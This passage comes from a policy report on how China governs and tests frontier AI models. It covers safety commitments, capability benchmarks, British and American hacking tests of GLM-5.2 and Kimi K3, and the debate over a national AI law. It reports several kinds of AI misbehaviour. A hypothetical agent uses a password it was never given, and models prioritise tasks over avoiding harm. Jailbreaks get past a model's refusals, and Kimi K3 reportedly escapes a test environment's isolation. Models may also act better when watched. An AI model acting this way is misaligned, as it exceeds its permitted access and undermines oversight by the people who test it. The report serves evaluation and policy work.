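Afterwards, the port operator would have to report the disruption under the CAC's binding rule if it was serious enough. The software firm could follow the emergency guidelines by suspending its service and looking for the cause. The guidelines also mention retraining, which would change the model itself, as a way to contain an incident. But the software firm only rents the model, and the guidelines cannot force the developer in Hangzhou to retrain it.

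The firm can repair its own agent by removing its access to old emails. But if the agent's tendency to use a password it was never given comes from the underlying model, other agents built on that model may have the same fault. Researchers from China Mobile and a Beijing university found a similar problem when they gave agents tasks that could be completed only by doing harm. Most of the frontier models they tested prioritized the task over avoiding harm in a majority of cases. China Mobile is also helping to draft the mandatory standard, so at least one of the drafters has colleagues who know about the problem.

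A warning to the model's other customers would help. In paragraph 9 of the May policy, the departments propose exploring a system for sharing information about security problems in the agent supply chain, which includes access to models. For now, the agent documents do not require the software firm to tell the developer what happened, or the developer to tell anyone else.

Ethics review is the only binding procedure that could apply to the model earlier. In April 2026 MIIT and nine other institutions issued the final AI ethics measures, which require companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed. The measures also kept the draft's additional expert review for some projects. The Hangzhou developer might have needed both reviews. But a committee that meets before training cannot test the model, and whether it would ask for tests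 later depends on supporting standards that CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute still plan to write.

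## Who tests Chinese frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and what do the tests show?

Chinese law does not require tests for dangerous capabilities, so testing is done by developers who choose to do it, Chinese research organisations and state institutes, and foreign governments and non-profits. In the summer of 2026, British testers found that two leading Chinese open-weight models could hack about as well as American models released four to seven months earlier, and that the models' safeguards did little to prevent this. There is much less evidence on biological weapons and loss of control.

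### What developers promised

At the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul, leading AI companies from several countries signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their most capable models, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds. Zhipu AI, the Beijing company now called Z.ai, signed. In 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

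In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the Chinese *anquan* commitment released by the AI Industry Alliance, which is part of CAICT. Its text closely follows the Seoul commitments, so on paper the main Chinese developers have promised much the same things as their American competitors.

In July 2025 companies repeated the commitment under the name of CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign this time, but that is weak evidence of how it tests its models, since the companies that signed in Seoul did not keep their promises. In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed another set of commitments from the alliance, on agent safety.

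### What developers have disclosed

Concordia AI found that five of China's ten leading developers had published safety test results with at least one release over the past year. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, a column in The Korea Times by Catherine Thorbecke of Bloomberg, cites the figure. The count does not separate tests for dangerous capabilities from other safety tests, such as those for offensive content, so fewer than five developers may report on extreme risks.

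Half of the leading Chinese developers release models without publishing any safety results. A lack of expertise in China is probably not the main reason, since Concordia found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026.

Z.ai has recently become more open about its models' hacking abilities. When it released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results on cyber capabilities or safeguards, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government. Two months later, Z.ai published two hacking scores for its next model, GLM-5.3, and held back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

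In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known software flaws. That put it ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). The result is advertising as well as a warning, because a company that wants to find flaws in its own software may well choose the model with the highest score.

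The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a broader comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine developers on an American school scale from A to F, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June 2026.

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic (best overall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |
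| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

The most relevant grade is for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people, and outside testing before release. All three Chinese companies failed. They did better on current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored higher than Meta, which is consistent with the priorities of Chinese regulation. Mistral, a French company, had the worst overall score, so poor safety practice is not unique to China.

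The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. A developer that tests its models carefully but keeps the results secret can look the same as one that never tests them. The institute also sent companies a survey, and Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not. The evidence stops on 3 June, so the experts could not consider the scores Z.ai published for GLM-5.3.

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document in which a developer describes the tests it will run and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. At least 12 companies worldwide had one by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

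### Red lines and yellow lines

Chinese developers could base such a document on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. The framework connects test results to decisions about a model. For each danger, testers set a red line at an intolerable level of risk and a yellow line below it as an early warning.

| Zone | Where the model stands | What should follow |
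|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Routine release, with continued monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Stronger safeguards and restricted release |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspension of development, release or both |

Suppose a developer is worried that its model could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. It might draw the yellow line at a written test, and treat the model as a possible danger once it beats human experts at explaining why laboratory experiments failed. It might draw the red line at a supervised trial in which beginners who use the model complete harmless but similar laboratory work that other beginners cannot. The written test is cheap enough to repeat for every new version. The trial is slow and expensive, but the developer needs it only after the model has crossed the yellow line. (This is an illustration and does not come from the framework.)

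Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia also tested Chinese and foreign models against such lines. They covered seven areas:

- cyberattacks
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- AI research that runs without human control
- deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems.

Every model landed in the green or yellow zone, and none crossed a red line.

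AI Frontiers considers the work a significant step because China had paid little attention to dangers such as strategic deception and the spread of CBRN weapons. The laboratory ran its tests with Inspect, software from Britain's AI Security Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the results showed that Chinese testing was becoming more like American and British testing, in both the risks it covers and the methods it uses.

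The reassuring results on red lines are out of date, because the tests are more than a year old and Chinese developers have since released much more capable models. The framework also sets its own red lines. A developer could adopt the same framework, put its red line slightly above its latest model's score, and truthfully report that it had never crossed that line.

### Concordia's risk index

Later in 2025 Concordia launched a platform that tests models repeatedly to track changes over time. It covers models from 15 leading developers, Chinese and foreign, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score, which is higher if it is better at potentially dangerous tasks, and a safety score, which is higher if it is better at things such as refusing harmful requests. A risk index combines the two scores and is highest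 for very capable models with poor safeguards.

A simplified calculation, which is not Concordia's own formula, illustrates this by multiplying each model's capability score by the share of harmful requests it answers.

| | Capability score | Harmful requests answered | Index | Index if someone removes the refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 10% | 8 | 80 |
| Model B | 50 | 60% | 30 | 50 |

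Model B ranks as the greater risk on the index, although it is less capable, because it answers most harmful requests. But if both models are open-weight, a criminal can retrain them until they stop refusing, which makes Model A more dangerous. For an open-weight model, the capability score is therefore a better guide to what a determined attacker could do, while the index better describes the risk from casual users who run the model unmodified.

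The index has other limits. It is not a probability, so a doubling does not mean that a catastrophe has become twice as likely. An increase could come from better capabilities, worse safeguards or both, and only the separate scores show which. For loss of control, Concordia also relies on indirect evidence such as honesty tests. It reasons that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. Such tests are sensible as an early warning, but an honest model could still cause harm by mistake, and a model may behave better in a test than in actual use.

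In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia found that the highest risk index recorded for any model had risen in all four areas within a year. It rose by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. A single model can set a new record, so these figures do not describe the typical model.

Trends differed between model families. The risk indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax reached high levels early, then fell in the three areas of misuse. The index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biology, while those for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models stayed low throughout. Concordia also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, were much more capable than other models but about equally safe.

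Some of the results are worrying by themselves. Four models beat human experts at finding mistakes in biological laboratory procedures, which is help that someone who had tried and failed to make a weapon would want. In one test of harmful biology requests, only 15 percent of the models refused more than 80 percent of them, and 35 percent refused less than 20 percent. But experts also find mistakes by carrying out and observing the work, and a written test cannot measure whether a beginner could follow a model's advice in a real laboratory.

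The headline of Concordia's report for the first quarter of 2026 was that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the Shanghai AI conference on 19 July 2026. The following month, it announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If Concordia changed its tests or its formula for the new version, part of that rise could come from the change, so it may not be comparable with the increases of 17 to 50 percent in the first report.

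### The state's own benchmarks

CAICT has run a safety benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models, since April 2024. The first version included some questions about extreme risks, under headings such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. In 2025, though, CAICT published results only on models' tendency to invent facts and on the security of models that write software.

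In its software tests in July 2025, CAICT examined two models from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. It rated the risk of one model as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. ChinAI points out that CAICT withholds the models' names in most of its results. Anonymity may persuade companies to take part, but a hospital choosing a model cannot tell which two were rated high-risk. Named results could also help CAICT's alliance, which collects the companies' safety commitments, show which companies keep them.

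In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which added a section on frontier safety covering self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. AI Safety in China calls this the most thorough revision so far, but adds that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, and that it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

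The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. One would expect this if developers had trained their models mainly to pass content checks.

Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to register. CAICT tests the companies that register for a round in June and July, then issues certificates and publicises results.

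A second state benchmark is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 a research centre under the industry ministry (MIIT) began looking for companies and experts to help build it, according to Chen (2026), *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The centre argued that existing frameworks were not good enough for complex safety problems. Yet its plan covers content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the standard for registering chatbots. If the centre adopts that standard's list unchanged, its benchmark will not specifically cover extreme risks either.

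### GLM-5.2 in British and American tests

The most detailed public results on a Chinese model concern GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it alongside DeepSeek's V4-Pro and describes the work in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

AISI gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest need a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually require an expert with at least ten years of experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

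A longer test measured whether a model could plan and carry out a whole attack. The model started with a foothold in a simulated company network of about 20 machines and had to complete 32 steps in sequence, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse. GLM-5.2 initially matched Opus 4.6 but stalled at step 11. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the short tasks because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

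Based on both tests, AISI estimates that these models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Defenders therefore have less time to fix their software after a new hacking ability appears in a guarded American model and before anyone can download a model with a similar ability. A lag in months may be misleading, though, when progress comes in jumps. In April 2026, two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances AISI has ever measured, and AISI does not claim that open models will match them within four to seven months.

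The tests were cheap to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at the simulated network cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, so ten attempts would cost about $460 and $12. Several people in China told Graylin and colleagues that American limits on computing power can undermine safety by leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing. The limits may well hurt other safety research, but for tests like these, the scarce resource is more likely to be specialists who can build a realistic network and interpret what the model does in it.

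CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and reached a similar result. It also found the model's hacking abilities comparable to those of Opus 4.6, and its general abilities comparable to those of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. One of its tests was ExploitBench, in which a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and must build the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, compared with 38.1 percent for Opus 4.8 and 57.2 percent for Mythos Preview.

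CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 requests for hacking help that openly stated a malicious purpose, and it usually refused even when CAISI used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. Attackers have no reason to announce their intentions, so the second result is more relevant to real attacks.

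GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the test. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the test does not show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone who wanted to make a biological weapon.

The non-profit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This differs from CAISI's results, probably because the testers phrased their tasks differently. CAISI got refusals when it declared a malicious purpose and none when it asked for technical work, so SaferAI's result is what one would expect if most of its tasks were technical.

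SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test with it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A criminal may get more help from a slightly weaker model that complies than from the best model if it keeps refusing.

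### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2. AISI and CAISI tested it jointly in July 2026 and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Some figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
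| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model could run any code it liked on the target | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better at hacking than GLM-5.2 and clearly worse than the best American models. It completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that if Kimi K3 is given a foothold and told to attack, it can break into small, weakly defended company networks without human help. The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones, because nobody was defending it and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The safeguards did not stop Kimi K3 from trying any of this. The assessment does not cover the reported incident in which Kimi K3 got around the isolation of a British test environment.

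These results also show how quickly Chinese models have improved. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI rated it the most capable Chinese model, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 may do better in general tests than in hacking because Moonshot trained it on the answers of an Anthropic model, as Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, has alleged. Those answers would contain little offensive hacking, because Anthropic blocks advanced requests about it. This explanation is a guess that relies on an accusation, and the scores would look the same if Moonshot had simply not made hacking a priority. Either way, the weakness may not last, because a developer can train for hacking directly, as Z.ai did by having GLM-5.3 practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled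 environments.

### How far to trust the results

All the testers have their own interests. Z.ai sells the model it tests. CAICT depends on companies that volunteer, and Concordia exists to promote AI safety. CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China over AI. AISI and CAISI agree closely about GLM-5.2, but they also work together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they worked independently.

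Weak safeguards are the best-supported finding about Chinese models because both Chinese and foreign testers have reported them. Concordia found that most frontier models had inadequate safeguards in biology, CAICT found that many Chinese agents did not reliably refuse malicious tasks, and CAISI found that GLM-5.2 helped build attacks without objecting. These organisations used different tests and have no common interest in making Chinese models look bad.

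Outsiders have unusually good access to open-weight models. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without asking Z.ai for permission. It warns that the version on Z.ai's service might behave differently, especially in tests of safeguards, because a company can add filters there. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when it was tested, and testers ran only a selection of tests because of the way the model was hosted. No published test covers the models that Chinese developers use only inside their companies, although those models matter a great deal for loss of control.

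Comparisons between reports need care even when the test has the same name. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24.4 percent in the joint one. The American score used for comparison rose much more, from 57.2 percent for the best American model in the first report to an average of 76.2 percent for the leading models in the second. The gap therefore grew from 36 to 52 points, although both reports tested the same GLM model.

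CAISI and AISI also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The gap in the table therefore reflects what the models can do. It overstates the advantage a criminal would get from the public version of an American model, which still has all its safeguards.

### Can a bad result stop a release?

None of these results can legally stop a Chinese company from releasing a model. Under the framework of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia, a developer should suspend work on a model that crosses a red line, but neither organisation can order a developer to do so. CAICT can refuse a certificate, but no law requires developers to have one. Companies that break the Seoul or Beijing commitments risk embarrassment, though there has been little so far.

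The CAC could ask about a worrying test result when a company files a public chatbot, but no rule sets a score at which officials must refuse the filing. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has advised on Chinese AI rules, said in an interview cited by ChinAI that China does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. She said the system instead relies on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

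Foreign testers have no authority over Chinese developers, and they usually finish their assessments after the weights are public. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai had published the weights, when no one could take them back. For Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's stated deadline for releasing the weights. The model had completed a simulated attack on a company network, and its safeguards had not interfered. Moonshot could consider these findings before the deadline, but it alone could decide how to respond.

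## Why is there still no AI law with duties for frontier models?

A national AI law could let a regulator hold back a model like Kimi K3 after a worrying test result. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work on an AI law, but the government has not published a draft. Officials have written narrower rules instead, and some influential scholars argue that this is the better method. In 2026 senior officials began to promise faster progress on a comprehensive law, but they left open whether it would impose duties on frontier model developers.

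### From an "AI law" to "healthy development"

The State Council announced the planned law a few months after ChatGPT launched. In a 2023 forum, DigiChina took this as a sign that the government was thinking about AI more broadly than in its rules for generative AI. The forum's editor, Graham Webster, cautioned that an announced law may never be passed.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted that the wording of the official plans had changed by 2025. Late that year, *AI Safety in China* described the newer plans as vaguer than the 2023 announcement and concluded that the law was still under consideration but not urgent.

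The 2026 legislative plan of the National People's Congress Standing Committee, which passes most Chinese laws, supports that reading. None of the 15 bills already under review or the 19 due for a first review is an AI law. The plan also has a third group of preparatory projects, which officials are to research and draft and which the Committee will review if circumstances allow. In this group, the plan names 22 laws, including a telecommunications law and a revised blood donation law, and then lists a few areas without naming any law. The "healthy development" of AI is one of these areas, along with online violence and support for agriculture.

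An AI bill could still move ahead of higher-ranked bills, because the Committee's plan leaves room for any law needed to carry out the Party leadership's decisions, including those on national security and new industries. But the AI bill's low ranking shows that the leadership had not decided to speed it up by April 2026, when the Committee last revised the plan.

Officials sounded keener on an AI law as the year went on. On 9 March the Standing Committee promised only to "strengthen research" on AI legislation, according to CGTN (2026), the international arm of China's state broadcaster. Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, said the government would speed up that research, as Xinhua's *Minister* (2026) reports. In May the State Council included faster work on comprehensive AI legislation in its yearly plan, along with separate rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important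 uses of AI, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). The regulatory newsletter Ctrl+AI+Reg (2026) adds that the Party's Central Committee had approved the plan.

The strongest statement came on 31 July, when a spokesperson for the NDRC, the state's economic planner, said at a briefing that China would speed up the legislative process for an AI law. The Politburo had called for a better system of AI governance the day before. The law firm Merits & Tree, in its monthly digest *人工智能月刊* (2026), took this to mean that work on the law had sped up. Its summary of the briefing gives no timetable.

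According to Reuters, Sun Xiaobo of the Foreign Ministry spoke in August only of faster *research* into AI legislation. But in the official English text of his speech, *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026) said that China was "accelerating law-making in the field of AI". This is a stronger claim, because research can go on for years without producing a bill. However, Sun is a diplomat who was listing China's achievements for foreign guests, so his wording is weak evidence of how far the drafters have got.

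It is also uncertain what kind of law they are working on. In May, vice justice minister Wu Zeng mentioned the AI law under the heading of promoting science and technology, together with a law for drones and other low-flying aircraft (Huanqiu, 2026). Xinhua likewise describes the aim as fostering innovation. In July, the cities of Xiamen and Hangzhou published draft regulations of this type to promote their AI industries, and Merits & Tree reports that Hangzhou's also calls for risk assessment and emergency response. A national law on the same pattern might place few or no duties on frontier developers.

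### What scholars have proposed

At least three groups of legal scholars have drafted AI laws, but none of the drafts is a government bill or legally binding. Such drafts sometimes shape the official text, but not always. DigiChina describes how scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, drafted a personal information law in 2005 at the request of a government office. The project stalled for years, and little of their draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. Geopolitechs finds that much of the academic debate on AI seems to have had limited influence on policy.

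The first draft of an AI law came from another CASS team, led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui, in August 2023. DigiChina's *Translation* (2023) gives the text in English. The draft's main tool is a "negative list" of AI activities that would need a government permit before anyone could develop or release them. Requiring a permit for development would be a major change from the current rules.

The draft also devotes an article to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products. An independent body made up mainly of outsiders would have to produce an annual "social responsibility report" on these models. Two other articles call for humans to keep control of AI through supervision and technical means, even when a system operates autonomously.

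Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, writing in the 2023 forum, saw these articles as evidence that Chinese experts were beginning to share international concerns about frontier AI. He also found the draft unclear on the most important point, how officials would compile the negative list. The draft does not define a foundation model either. The team later expanded it, and *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* combines permits and registration with separate duties for developers and providers, and rules on liability and enforcement.

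The rival draft, dated March 2024, relies more on liability. In *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, Zhang, Yang and their colleagues set out when developers, providers or users would be liable for the misuse of AI. They also wanted to let developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases, which would considerably benefit the industry. According to *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, the draft gives special attention to "critical AI" and includes penalties. It would also require developers, providers and users to take the technical and management measures needed to keep AI safe and reliable.

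In a 2024 talk published as *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that both drafts contained several provisions relevant to frontier safety. A permit can stop a dangerous project before it starts, while a liability rule makes the company pay afterwards, which encourages care as long as the company can afford the damage. A start-up whose model helped someone cause an epidemic could never compensate the victims, so liability would give it little reason to be careful beyond the risk of bankruptcy.

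A third group, at Nanjing University, published a draft "AI Basic Law" in April 2026. AI Safety in China describes it as 13 pages of principles that leave the details to ministries and later rules, compared with about 30 pages for each earlier draft. It would ban certain uses of AI, including for terrorism and harming national security. A longer list of high-risk activities includes using AI in critical infrastructure, courts, schools and hospitals. AI would also count as high-risk if its capabilities, such as large-scale dissemination, automated decision-making or "social mobilization", could lead to systemic risk.

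These capabilities fit a system that influences crowds better than they fit one that can design a pathogen. A regulator could probably stretch "automated decision-making" to cover a powerful agent, but the text does not suggest that reading. The lead author, Chen Kun, has argued for four separate laws, including one on risk regulation. If legislators adopted his plan, duties for frontier models would probably have to wait for the one on risk regulation.

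The drafts would deal quite differently with the hypothetical Hangzhou model, which turned out to be good at hacking in its third month of training. Under the CASS approach, the company would have needed a permit beforehand if such models were on the list. But nobody knew then that the model would learn to write attack code, so a list based on dangerous abilities would not have covered it at the start unless officials also used an earlier measure, such as the computing power the company planned to use.

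Scholars were still proposing laws in the autumn. In its newsletter of 15 October 2026, Concordia AI covered expert draft AI laws again.

### The case for a comprehensive law

In late 2025, Zhou Hui made the fullest argument for a law in a long journal essay, which AI Safety in China summarises. He thinks the current mix of principles, sector-specific rules and low-ranking regulations suffers from weak implementation, poor coordination and unclear authority. He wants one law to cover the whole life of an AI system, from design and training to retirement. He argues against developing AI first and regulating it later, because the risks are systemic and call for early action. He also thinks a law would give China more influence over international rules.

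Unlike most Chinese proposals, the essay deals directly with catastrophe. Zhou cites scientists who warn that a misaligned superintelligent system could threaten human survival. He wants a legal "safety valve" that, once a comprehensive law is in place, would let the State Council temporarily suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk technologies. Officials could use it only under strict conditions meant to prevent abuse.

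Much would depend on who decides that the conditions are met. An emergency power is most useful early, when the evidence is still uncertain, but strict conditions may require evidence that is available only after something has gone wrong. The State Council would also need people inside or close to the laboratories to tell it about a dangerous model, and a power to suspend does not by itself provide them.

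The number of bodies issuing AI rules supports his complaint about unclear authority. Seven departments issued the Interim Measures, ten institutions issued the AI ethics measures, and three issued the policy on agents. Concordia AI's Jason Zhou noticed the same problem in the CASS draft, which does not explain how its permits would relate to the ethics reviews that the science ministry oversaw at the time. A developer could get different answers from two authorities about the same project. A law could name one lead regulator and define what the others must do.

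The overlap may also have slowed the law itself, since every department with a role in AI could lose authority under a new division of powers. This is a guess, as the public record does not show any ministry blocking a draft.

Support for a comprehensive law may have weakened among scholars. In 2024 a Beihang University journal invited the scholars who led both early drafts to discuss whether a law was necessary and feasible. In the resulting symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), the editors wrote that most academics now wanted faster legislation but still disagreed strongly about its aims, structure and specific rules. By late 2025 Zhou conceded that Chinese legal experts had no consensus on whether China needed a comprehensive law at all.

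### The case for waiting

Zhang Linghan, who led the rival draft, has become a prominent defender of the step-by-step approach. In 2025 she argued in two newspaper essays that the new wording of the legislative plans did not mean the project had stalled. According to Concordia AI's summary, she thinks AI requires changes across the legal system, many of which legislators can make when they revise other laws. One of her examples is the Road Traffic Safety Law, which could cover assisted driving. The Standing Committee has scheduled a revision of that law for first review in 2026, well ahead of any AI law. It had already added the short AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law through a revision.

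Her method works well where a law already governs the activity. Legislators who want safer self-driving cars can revise an existing car law that already provides for a regulator, licences and penalties. No comparable law covers the training of general-purpose models, so legislators have less to revise.

Zhang (2026), in *Progressive AI regulation*, also makes a positive case for narrow rules. She writes that Chinese regulators have avoided regulating AI in the abstract and acted when a particular use began to cause "tangible social concerns". Officials call this style of legislation the "small incision". At the same press conference where Wu Zeng promised work on an AI law, the vice minister praised small incisions for allowing a fast response.

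Agency rules are much faster to write than a comprehensive law and easier to correct, as the rule on AI companions shows. The CAC published a draft in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other agencies in April 2026, and the rule took effect on 15 July. Between the two versions, the drafters narrowed the scope from all human-like AI to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. They also dropped a requirement for a human to take over the conversation in cases such as suicidal thoughts, and added a ban on virtual partners for minors.

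Supporters of waiting also worry about fixing the rules too early. AI Safety in China reports that two state media articles in April 2026 called the conditions for a unified law "not ripe", partly because such a law would be too rigid for a fast-changing technology. Yao Xu's essay *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (Fudan University, 2026) similarly argues for legislating in small, quick steps. Yao notes that the wider effects of a new invention may become visible only after ten years or so.

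The worry is reasonable, since a law written in 2023 might have focused on chatbots and barely covered agents. But legislators can put stable matters, such as who may inspect a laboratory, in the law and leave the tests and limits to standards that experts revise every year. The Nanjing scholars propose roughly this.

Another reason to wait is the cost to companies, especially small ones. If a permit takes six months, Alibaba can probably work on something else in the meantime, but a start-up with one model and enough money for a year may not survive. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring permits only from the few companies that train the most powerful models. The Nanjing draft's long list of high-risk uses would affect many more firms, including small ones that only adapt someone else's model for a school or a hospital.

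The main weakness of regulating in small steps is that regulators act only after they see harm. That worked for AI companions, but the first visible harm from an extreme risk might be the catastrophe itself. Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack can provide earlier warnings, but regulators can't count on a smaller incident happening first.

Some legislators seem to want a middle course. Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a worldwide problem and had to balance regulating the technology with protecting it. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) takes an article by Wang Hongyu, an official at the Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, as a sign of a tailored approach with considerable continuity. If that reading is right, the eventual law may look more like the Nanjing draft than the CASS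 one.

### What a law could do that standards cannot

China can use standards to set better tests, for example for self-replication, without passing a new law. But standards are much less useful for deciding who has power over a company, because they cannot authorise an official to enter a laboratory or stop a training run.

The table compares a law with a State Council regulation and a mandatory standard. It is based on China's general rules on legislation and standards, which no government document applies to frontier models in this way.

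| Possible measure | Law | State Council regulation | Mandatory standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require safety tests before a product goes on sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Require a permit to train a powerful model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Name a lead regulator and give it power to inspect | Yes | Yes, within existing laws | No |
| Suspend dangerous work inside a company | Yes | Probably, with limits | No |
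| Create a new crime | Yes | No | No |

A law could also protect employees who report a dangerous model to the authorities, and settle who pays when an open-weight model causes harm. It could require outside checks and penalize refusal. The US state of Illinois did part of this in July 2026 with a law requiring large AI developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Merits & Tree.

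The State Council could create a permit for frontier models by regulation, without a new law from the National People's Congress. A regulation would be quicker to make than a law and easier to revise. The CAC could then write the detailed procedures, and TC260 could write the tests. Such a regulation would fit the preference for narrow, "small incision" rules, since it would apply to only a handful of developers.

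## Why is it hard to decide which models to regulate and to check that they are safe?

A permit system for frontier models would need a clear threshold for which models count as frontier, and tests that officials could trust for the models above it. TC260 proposed a threshold in 2024 but gave no figure. The easiest things to measure about a model, such as the computing power used to train it, are only a rough guide to what it can do. Testing is also difficult because even the developers cannot fully explain how their models work.

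### A threshold without a number

In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 proposed registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold", along with systems in particular industries. Registered systems would need safety protection at every stage, including the research, development and testing stages that the Interim Measures largely exempt.

It is hard to tell which systems TC260 had in mind. Computing capacity could mean the number of operations used to train the model or the power of the machines that run the finished model. Reasoning has no agreed unit, and the usual Chinese word for it, *tuili* (推理), also means inference, or running a trained model.

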